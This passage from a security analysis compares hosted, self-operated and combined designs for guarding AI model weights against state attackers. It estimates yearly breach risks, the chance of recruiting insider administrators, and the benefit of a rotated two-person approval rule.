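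Suppose a stronger attacker makes every risk in the example five times as high. The hosted design then has a 14.5% yearly risk, and self-operation is better as long as the developer's own-error risk stays below about 12.3%. That limit is still about two and a half times the developer's own-error risk with a hosted provider, which is now 5%, so a stronger attacker does not change the choice if all the risks grow by the same factor. The combined design now has a 4.7% risk, because its two checks each fail 15% of the time and the shared cause occurs 2.5% of the time. That is about a third of the hosted design's risk, up from a fifth.

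The risks would probably not grow equally. Many states already target a hosted vendor because of its other customers, so adding this developer would lead to few extra attempts. However, an attacker who got in would find the developer's weights unusually attractive. The vendor's ability to see activity across many customers would also help less, because an operation against one customer leaves no pattern across the others, though the vendor might still recognise the attacker's tools from earlier operations.

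In the self-operated design, the attacker would shift its attention to the six administrators. It could bribe them, threaten them or break into their devices. If each administrator has a 0.3% chance of being recruited in a given year, the chance that the attacker recruits at least one is 1 − 0.997⁶, or 1.8%. That alone would use up most of the 2.5% allowance in the original example.

Requiring two administrators to approve every important change would reduce this risk sharply. If the recruitments are independent, the chance that at least two of the six are working for the attacker is only 0.013%. A determined intelligence service would try to make them dependent, for instance by using one recruited administrator to approach another. The SL5 draft includes NIST's suggestion to rotate the approvers. Six people can form 15 pairs, so with rotation the attacker could not easily predict which two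 it needed.

The developer can impose the two-person rule on its own staff and check that they follow it. It can ask a hosted vendor to impose the same rule, but it cannot choose or vet the vendor's staff or see their approvals. This limitation matters less in the combined design, because a vendor employee recruited by an attacker could defeat only one of the two checks.
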